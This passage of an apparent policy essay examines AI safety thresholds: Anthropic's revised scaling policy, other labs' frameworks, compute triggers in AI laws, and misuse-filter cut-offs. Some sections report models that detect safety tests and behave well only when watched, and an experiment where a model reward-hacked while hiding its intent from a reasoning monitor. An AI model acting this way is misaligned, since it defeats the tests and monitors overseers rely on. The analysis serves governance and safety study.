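| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones; tests every six months instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one; a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
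| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No commitment to pause; regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; a trust that oversees Anthropic can demand outside review; revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |

### What replaced the pause

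Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated the commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in December, keeps a fixed threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and requires protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for any model that reaches it. For more advanced dangers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, which amounts to a safety case, but it does not promise to meet this standard if its rivals don't.

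Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

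Anthropic attributed the rewrite to three problems: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the highest standards by itself. One example it gave of such a standard is RAND's security standard for stopping the most capable state attackers. RAND considers meeting that standard "currently not possible".

A developer's action threshold depends on its rivals. Suppose two developers have similar models, and attackers blocked by one would mostly switch to the other. Safeguards at one developer then prevent only a tenth of the harm, or 10 instead of 100. Subtracting the safeguards' cost of 1 leaves a loss of 9 from a miss, so that developer's threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If both add safeguards, they spend 2 in total and prevent all the harm, so their joint threshold is 2%. At a 5% chance of danger, each developer, deciding alone,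 would release without safeguards, although everyone would be better off if both added them. This supports Anthropic's claim that it faces a collective problem. It is also a strong argument for binding rules on all developers, because each one can truthfully say that its own restraint achieves little.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very costly measures or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A developer's own interpretation of a test therefore deserves less trust when crossing the threshold would burden the developer more.

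Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after studying it, because Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, the risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally, and they thought it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not honour. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic will be assessing its own work.

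For example, Anthropic assessed itself this way in October 2026. It had set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal almost three months early, based on its own comparison. This is real progress if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic did not need an outsider's assessment to mark the goal as complete.

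### Did the commitment give way under pressure?

Critics say that Anthropic dropped its promise just as keeping it might have become painful. Some report that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen jobs because they believed this. The critics argue that a policy does not commit a company to anything if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

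Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had the formal power to revise its policy. But the exception in the first version covered only cases like a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, so a reader in 2023 had little reason to expect ordinary competition to end the commitment. Some smaller revisions also relaxed a requirement around the time it became inconvenient. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before applying it. Other revisions added oversight,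 such as the trust's power to demand outside review.

The if-then rule led Anthropic to build classifiers, but Anthropic abandoned the rule before it could have required the company to stop. A laboratory that wants its threshold to last longer could let someone other than its managers approve changes, or apply any weaker rule only to models it has not yet started training. The second option would make managers decide on the weaker rule before knowing which model would benefit from it.

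### A threshold crossed and a release paused

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had found that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

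METR, an outside reviewer, also had trouble with this question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data, so it was uncertain largely because the measurement is difficult.

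Under the current policy, crossing the AI research threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, but not to a pause. Three weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

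Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. The delay shows that a company can use its own judgement to hold a model back, without a rule that forces it to, but outsiders have little to check that judgement against. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and the company decides what counts as satisfactory.

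Anthropic also announced a rule that needs no estimate of risk. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei suggests that developers in general wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert probing, but not for a study like the biology trial that newer models overtook.

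### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under some developers' frameworks, reaching a threshold stops release or development, while under others it brings in stricter safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues put Meta's 2025 framework in the first group and Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the second.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic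 had taken the same precaution two months earlier.

Google DeepMind gives the safety case a larger role. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" must go through a safety case review before it is released outside the company. For advanced AI research capabilities, the review can also cover large-scale internal use. Google therefore uses the threshold to trigger the review, then decides what to do with the model based on the safety case.

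All three companies' policies allow them to respond to competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google's adoption of some measures depends on what the rest of the field does. If each company waits for the others, all three could lower their standards without breaking their own policies.

### Models that suspect a test

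A threshold is reliable only if the test behind it is, and OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when it is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their developers release them, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

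Suppose 5% of models like the new one are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 1% action threshold, so the laboratory can release it. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing rises to 3.1%, so a pass no longer justifies release. In this example, a pass justifies release only if the test catches at least 83% of dangerous models.

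A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion may not change what the model does. It also matters how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use, because it can save its bad behaviour for real users. A model that always thinks it may be in a test can't do this.

A laboratory can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work. AIAIAI.FYI reports, for example, that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. If the model behaves worse in real work than in tests, the laboratory should stop treating passed tests as grounds for release.

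A safety case also has this problem, because most of its evidence comes from the same tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes. In a safety case, a laboratory can at least discuss this weakness and bring in other evidence, whereas one that follows a threshold mechanically would simply record a pass.

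### Hazards missing from the list

Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment running through all of its behaviour. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the report covers the dangers that matter. If this is false, the model could cause a catastrophe even if the other seven claims are true.

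Suppose a safety case covers five hazards, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is about 0.5%, half the action threshold. If there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe nobody has thought of, the total is 1.5%. Better evidence on the five hazards could not bring that below 1%. Yet the safety case would look more convincing as the evidence accumulated, which is why Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety. Engineers developed the method for mature systems whose failure modes they mostly understood.

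The listed hazards can together pose too much risk even if each is acceptable alone. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and rarely say how they judge the total. Five hazards at 0.3% each would all fall below a 1% threshold, but their combined risk would exceed it.

A laboratory can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list hazards separately. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they have missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because teams with similar training will overlook the same things. Little overlap between the lists would be a clear warning that many hazards remain.

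Decision makers may also understand a safety case less well than its length suggests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Time pressure and AI-written documents weaken that inference. They propose that a decision maker should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if parts of it failed, and state what she does not understand. They tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but did not test it on real decision makers.

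Thresholds also fail to cover hazards that nobody has imagined, but some fixed safeguards can still help. If a laboratory first releases a model to a small group and monitors 30,000 uses, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. This doesn't work for faults that the monitor can't recognise or that cause a disaster the first time they occur.

### Making the safety case earn an exemption

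When a hazard has known and affordable safeguards, a laboratory should apply them automatically to every model at least as capable as the last one that needed them. Staff who thought a new model didn't need the safeguards could request an exception, but their safety case would have to show that every credible estimate of the danger was below the action threshold. An ambiguous test result would then leave the safeguards in place, so nobody would gain by keeping the evidence unclear.

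If the only adequate response is to hold the model back, that is too drastic a step to justify by ambiguity alone, and the laboratory needs a full case with estimates from several assessors. It should decide beforehand how to combine the estimates and have someone with no stake in the release check the result. The threshold is still useful for deciding when the laboratory must stop and make this case, as it does at Google DeepMind. It should be set somewhat below the level judged dangerous to leave a safety margin.

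### A flat prohibition

Some practices are better banned outright than judged case by case. Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, the text where a model works through a problem before answering. Monitors read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage, so a developer may be tempted to train the model to stop writing anything that shows them.

In an experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). With enough of this training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still often cheating. Anyone who judged the penalty's effect by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, while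 the monitors were losing much of their ability to catch the cheating.

The action-threshold formula helps little with such a decision, because the penalty distorts the evidence a laboratory would use to estimate the danger. Case-by-case judgement is likely to fail in a predictable direction, since each exception appears to work. A ban avoids this failure without anyone having to estimate how much a particular penalty would hide.

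The experiment covered only programming tasks. Under the ban, Google loses a direct way to discourage reasoning that actually leads to harm, and has to act on the model's behaviour instead. The ban also may not prevent indirect pressure on the reasoning, since a model that learns to make its answers look harmless may start to make its reasoning look harmless too.

The ban is unusually easy to enforce. Whether a penalty uses the reasoning text is a yes-or-no question, and software can check it before every training run. Anthropic's staff and METR's reviewers had far more information than this check needs, but they could not settle as clearly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

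## Writing the triggers in AI law

Legislators also need yes-or-no tests, because companies, regulators and courts all have to apply a law in the same way. An AI law has to specify which developers and models it covers, and when the state may restrict or stop a model. To decide who has duties, current laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a one-cue rule, since it compares one number with a threshold and ignores everything else about the model.

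### The figures in the laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these provisions since August 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the act, such as the rules for high-risk uses, which it proposed to delay. Developers rely on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice for the details. Neither is binding, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*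 notes that the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

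New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An amendment in March adopted California's two figures but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

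The main AI safety bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to LegiScan, the bill was referred to two House committees.

| Law | Compute line | Who has extra duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | no separate company test | in force |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | developers with revenue above $500 million a year | in force |
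| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | developers with revenue above $500 million a year | from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | developers above set levels of both revenue and AI spending | bill |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must also hire a licensed evaluator, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

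### Why legislators count operations

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The calculation takes almost no effort, and a regulator can check it against data-centre records. Developers can run a capability test only on a finished model, and experts can disagree about what the result means.

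Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. LawAI took the same view in its comments on a draft report to California's governor and recommended capability evaluations as a complement. Sara Hooker (2024) is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

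### Sorting real models

The next table sorts four models from 2024 and 2025 by whether their training compute exceeds California's threshold. Nobody knows for certain which of them were dangerous, so the table uses a stand-in for danger, which is whether the developer added special safeguards because the model might help people make biological weapons. Meta published its compute figure, while the others are rough outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

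| | Special safeguards | No special safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) | GPT-4.5 (probably above 10²⁶) |
| Below 10²⁶ | GPT-5 (possibly below 10²⁶) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) |

A legal trigger based on training compute could raise a false alarm for GPT-4.5 and miss GPT-5. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk for biological weapons in February 2025, then treated GPT-5 as a high risk six months later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train, because OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning than from a larger initial training run. If that is right, any compute threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 would also have covered GPT-4.5.

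The EU's lower line would cover all four models, turning the miss into a hit but adding a false alarm for Llama. This is worthwhile if the law only requires publishing a report. If a report costs $1 million and gives the government a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $10 billion in harm from a dangerous model, it is worth requiring whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. A law that stopped every model above the line would need much better evidence than a count of operations.

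### Cheaper training, copying and longer thinking

A fixed compute threshold becomes less informative as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in 27 months, so a new model could have it without crossing even the EU's threshold.

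DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the formula above, a third of the EU's threshold. It outperformed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier and trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meanwhile, richer companies keep training larger models, so more ordinary models cross the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵. Regulators may therefore want to raise the threshold to spare harmless models or lower it to catch efficient ones. The FRONTIER Act directs officials reviewing its thresholds to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds, but it only lets officials raise them. Under another bill, with a threshold of 10²⁶, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into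 frontier AI*. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, subject to objections from the Parliament and the member states.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens the cue further. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes fine-tuning an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that the much larger R1 model had worked through. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size gave only 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used to train the existing model.

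The original RAISE bill also covered models made by distillation, according to New York State Senate records. Alston & Bird, a law firm, says the clause applied only if the distillation used more than $5 million in compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have cost far less than that. The amended act uses California's definition, which has no distillation clause.

Users can also improve a model's performance after release by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* that developers could often train with a tenth of the compute and get the same performance by using at least ten times as much compute when the model runs. A training total leaves out the compute used to run the model, and an attacker who has downloaded the model decides how much of that to use.

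### Other triggers

Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but the government or an evaluator has to run them on every model that might be dangerous, and a developer testing its own model may not try hard to bring out its full ability. A law that relied only on test scores would also have no effect before the first test, while a compute threshold can trigger duties at the planning stage.

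Company size is almost as easy to check as compute. Anthropic supported SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies because those companies are less likely to build powerful models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposing that the law cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Such a law would cover everything those companies do, including models they use only internally and small models distilled from large ones.

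Revenue is a weaker cue because a laboratory can build powerful models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by counting spending, but a developer must also have revenue to qualify as large. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework. If Congress dropped the revenue condition, the framework requirement would cover that laboratory without adding any small firms.

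A coarse trigger followed by closer assessment avoids the expense of fully assessing every company. Suppose 200 companies train models, 20 of them spend more than a set threshold, and a full annual assessment costs $5 million per company. Assessing all 200 would cost $1 billion a year, while assessing the 20 would cost $100 million. The coarse trigger has to err toward including too many companies, though, because the assessors never see a dangerous model that it misses.

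### How companies adapt

When a simple rule becomes law, the firms it covers can find ways to exploit it, as banks did with capital rules. Suppose a safe corporate loan of £100 earns a bank £0.80 a year after expected losses and a risky one earns £1.60. The first Basel Accord required £8 of capital for either loan, so the bank makes 10% on its capital from the safe loan and 20% from the risky one, which gives it a reason to hold risky loans and sell safe ones. If the requirements were £4 for the safe loan and £12 for the risky one, the returns would be 20% and 13%, and the safe loan would be more attractive. In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, described how banks used securitisation, which repackages loans for sale, to cut their capital requirements with little or no reduction in their actual risk.

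A compute threshold creates a similar problem. Every developer with a model above the threshold has the same duties, so making the model safer does not reduce them. A developer can avoid the duties by stopping a training run just below the threshold or by distilling a larger model.

Complicated rules can be gamed too. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2016) studied German banks that switched to their own risk models under the second Basel Accord. Their estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the new approach had lower capital requirements but defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than reported.

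The safety frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers a similar opportunity. Each developer writes its own framework, including the risk levels at which it will act, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its promises. This makes the promises more credible, but it also rewards developers for promising less. The FRONTIER Act would have a new official at the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, much like the floor that worked well in the bank capital simulation.

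Companies may also resist precise triggers before they become law. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that firms prefer ambiguity because it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and rivals. He adds that when a trigger is badly set, false alarms create pressure to relax the rule and misses let harm build up unnoticed.

### Several requirements at once

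Regulators can make gaming harder by using more than one measure. In *The more the merrier?*, Marcus Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tested combinations of measures on large banks, using figures from 2005 and 2006, before many of them failed. They set a minimum for each measure and flagged any bank that fell below at least one. When the rule had to catch a high share of the failing banks, combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio and a measure of stable funding gave fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone. Each minimum could also be less strict than if that measure were used alone.

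Six invented AI models show how this works. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ operations, and the score comes from a test of dangerous skills.

| Model | Compute | Score | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | yes |
| B | 6 | 70 | yes |
| C | 20 | 20 | no |
| D | 8 | 25 | no |
| E | 3 | 40 | no |
| F | 2 | 10 | no |

A threshold on compute alone has to be 6 or lower to catch both dangerous models, which also flags C and D. A threshold on the score alone has to be 30 or lower, which also flags E. A law that covered any model with compute above 30 or a score above 60 would catch A and B without a false alarm.

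The word "or" matters because, with "and", the same two thresholds would catch neither dangerous model, and a developer could escape by staying below just one of them. Current American laws mostly use "and". SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework only if it meets both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The original RAISE bill covered large models only if their compute had also cost more than $100 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. A 30% fall in rental prices would have exempted a model of that size from the bill without making it any safer.

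Banks in 2005 mostly did not have to meet a leverage or stable-funding requirement, so they had little reason to manipulate those figures. Buckmann and colleagues' result therefore probably understates how much harder it is to evade all three measures than one when they are binding, and overstates how reliable each measure would then be. AI rules should combine measures that a developer cannot lower with the same trick. Distillation, for example, reduces training compute but not a model's score on a test of dangerous skills.

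### Rules and standards

A law can set a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is most worthwhile when the same situation occurs often. Only about a dozen companies build the most advanced AI models, and each new model raises different questions, which favours standards. But a standard gives a company less warning of what the law requires, and the regulator or judge who applies it must be able to understand the technology.

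New York moved away from a standard. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act has no such ban. Developers now have clearer duties, but they can fulfil all of them and still release a model that most experts consider too dangerous.

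The FRONTIER Act asks evaluators to apply a standard under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $5 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The precautions pass if the chance of disaster is 0.1% and fail if it is 1%, and two competent evaluators could easily differ by that much. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of calculable risk. In such cases the evaluator's probability estimate would be of little use, and fixed minimum safeguards would be a better basis for the law.

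A regulator can turn parts of a standard into rules as it learns. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and evaluators, and requires them to review the framework requirements every year. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that this bill would not let the Department of Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Developers would also hire their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

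### Who has to prove what

The two bills also differ in how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it can act first and justify itself later:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
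3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. A final order requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and Commerce can renew it only with a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

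Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk must also threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports too. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures, so the dispute is mainly about procedure. Hashim adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving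 the model available.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defends court approval as a protection against abuse of a substantial power, but agrees that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government can't use the power when needed. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compares the proposal to American workplace safety law, under which officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz replies that this law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible.

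The order of these steps matters less when the court rules faster. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $100 billion disaster, and blocking a harmless model costs $20 million a day. If the court takes ten days, leaving a dangerous model available has an expected cost of about $9.6 billion, while blocking a harmless one costs $200 million. The government should therefore block first if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. If the court could rule within a day, the break-even chance would be about the same, but each mistake would cost about a tenth as much. Anthropic's draft would therefore have most of the safety advantage of the FRONTIER Act if the court could issue temporary orders within hours.

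This calculation assumes that officials act in good faith. At the same daily rate, an official who wanted to punish a company could use a provisional order to cost it $900 million over 45 days. Commerce would run the hearing on its own order, and courts could review the order in that time only on constitutional grounds. Congress could reduce this danger by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while leaving it in force.

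Both bills leave open how likely a catastrophe must be. A judge who required proof that disaster was more likely than not would allow a model with a 30% chance of causing one, while a judge who required only a material risk might block a model with a 1% chance. The requirement that the danger be "imminent" is also hard to apply to a model that might be sabotaging research unnoticed, since the harm could be months away when the last chance to prevent it passes. Congress could specify a probability, or at least say that a small chance of a very large disaster is enough.

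The government will often struggle to prove its case because the developer holds most of the evidence. Drug laws deal with this by making the manufacturer show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The same rule for AI would require every developer to rule out dangers that current tests can't. A narrower solution would leave the burden of proof on the government but require the developer to hand over its test records immediately. If the developer withheld a test, or had never run one that the law required, the court could assume that the model would have failed it.

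## Decisions that repay detailed modelling

Lawmakers have to work from a few dozen models that differ in many ways, but a company running one of those models handles millions of requests a day. For decisions about that traffic, a simple rule can leave useful, easily collected information unused.

### Setting a misuse filter's cut-off

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for signs of misuse, and the developer must choose the score at which to block requests. A simple rule would be to keep last year's cut-off of 0.8. The fitted strategy is to have people label random samples of traffic and estimate how often requests in each score range are real misuse. In this invented example, reviewers labelled 2,000 requests in each range.

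| Score | Requests a day | Harmful, out of 2,000 | Estimated share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30,000 | 240 | 12% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| below 0.2 | 9,700,000 | 0 | see below |

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70% of requests with a score of 0.7 are harmful. This one is badly calibrated, because 12% of requests with scores around 0.7 are actually harmful, and the labels correct for that.

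If missing a harmful request is 49 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the formula from the release decision implies blocking any request whose chance of harm is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. That puts the cut-off at 0.6. If each wrongly blocked request counts as 1 and the lowest range is left out, the daily loss is about 94,000 at 0.6, compared with 109,000 at 0.4 and 244,000 at last year's cut-off of 0.8.

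The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is a close call. With 30 harmful requests in 2,000, the true share could be from 1.0% to 2.1%, which includes the 2% threshold. Labelling 8,000 requests instead would narrow that to about 1.2% to 1.8% if the observed share stayed at 1.5%, so a few days of reviewing would settle whether the true share is below the threshold.

The laboratory with eight past models and four indicators had two cases for each number it needed to estimate. This developer has 2,000 and can collect more at any time. It should keep labelling after it sets the cut-off, because attackers will reword their requests until the scores drop. The first sign of this would be a rising share of harmful requests in the lower score ranges.

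### The rule of three

Reviewers found nothing harmful among 2,000 requests with scores below 0.2, but the harmful share of such requests may still be above zero. If each request has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

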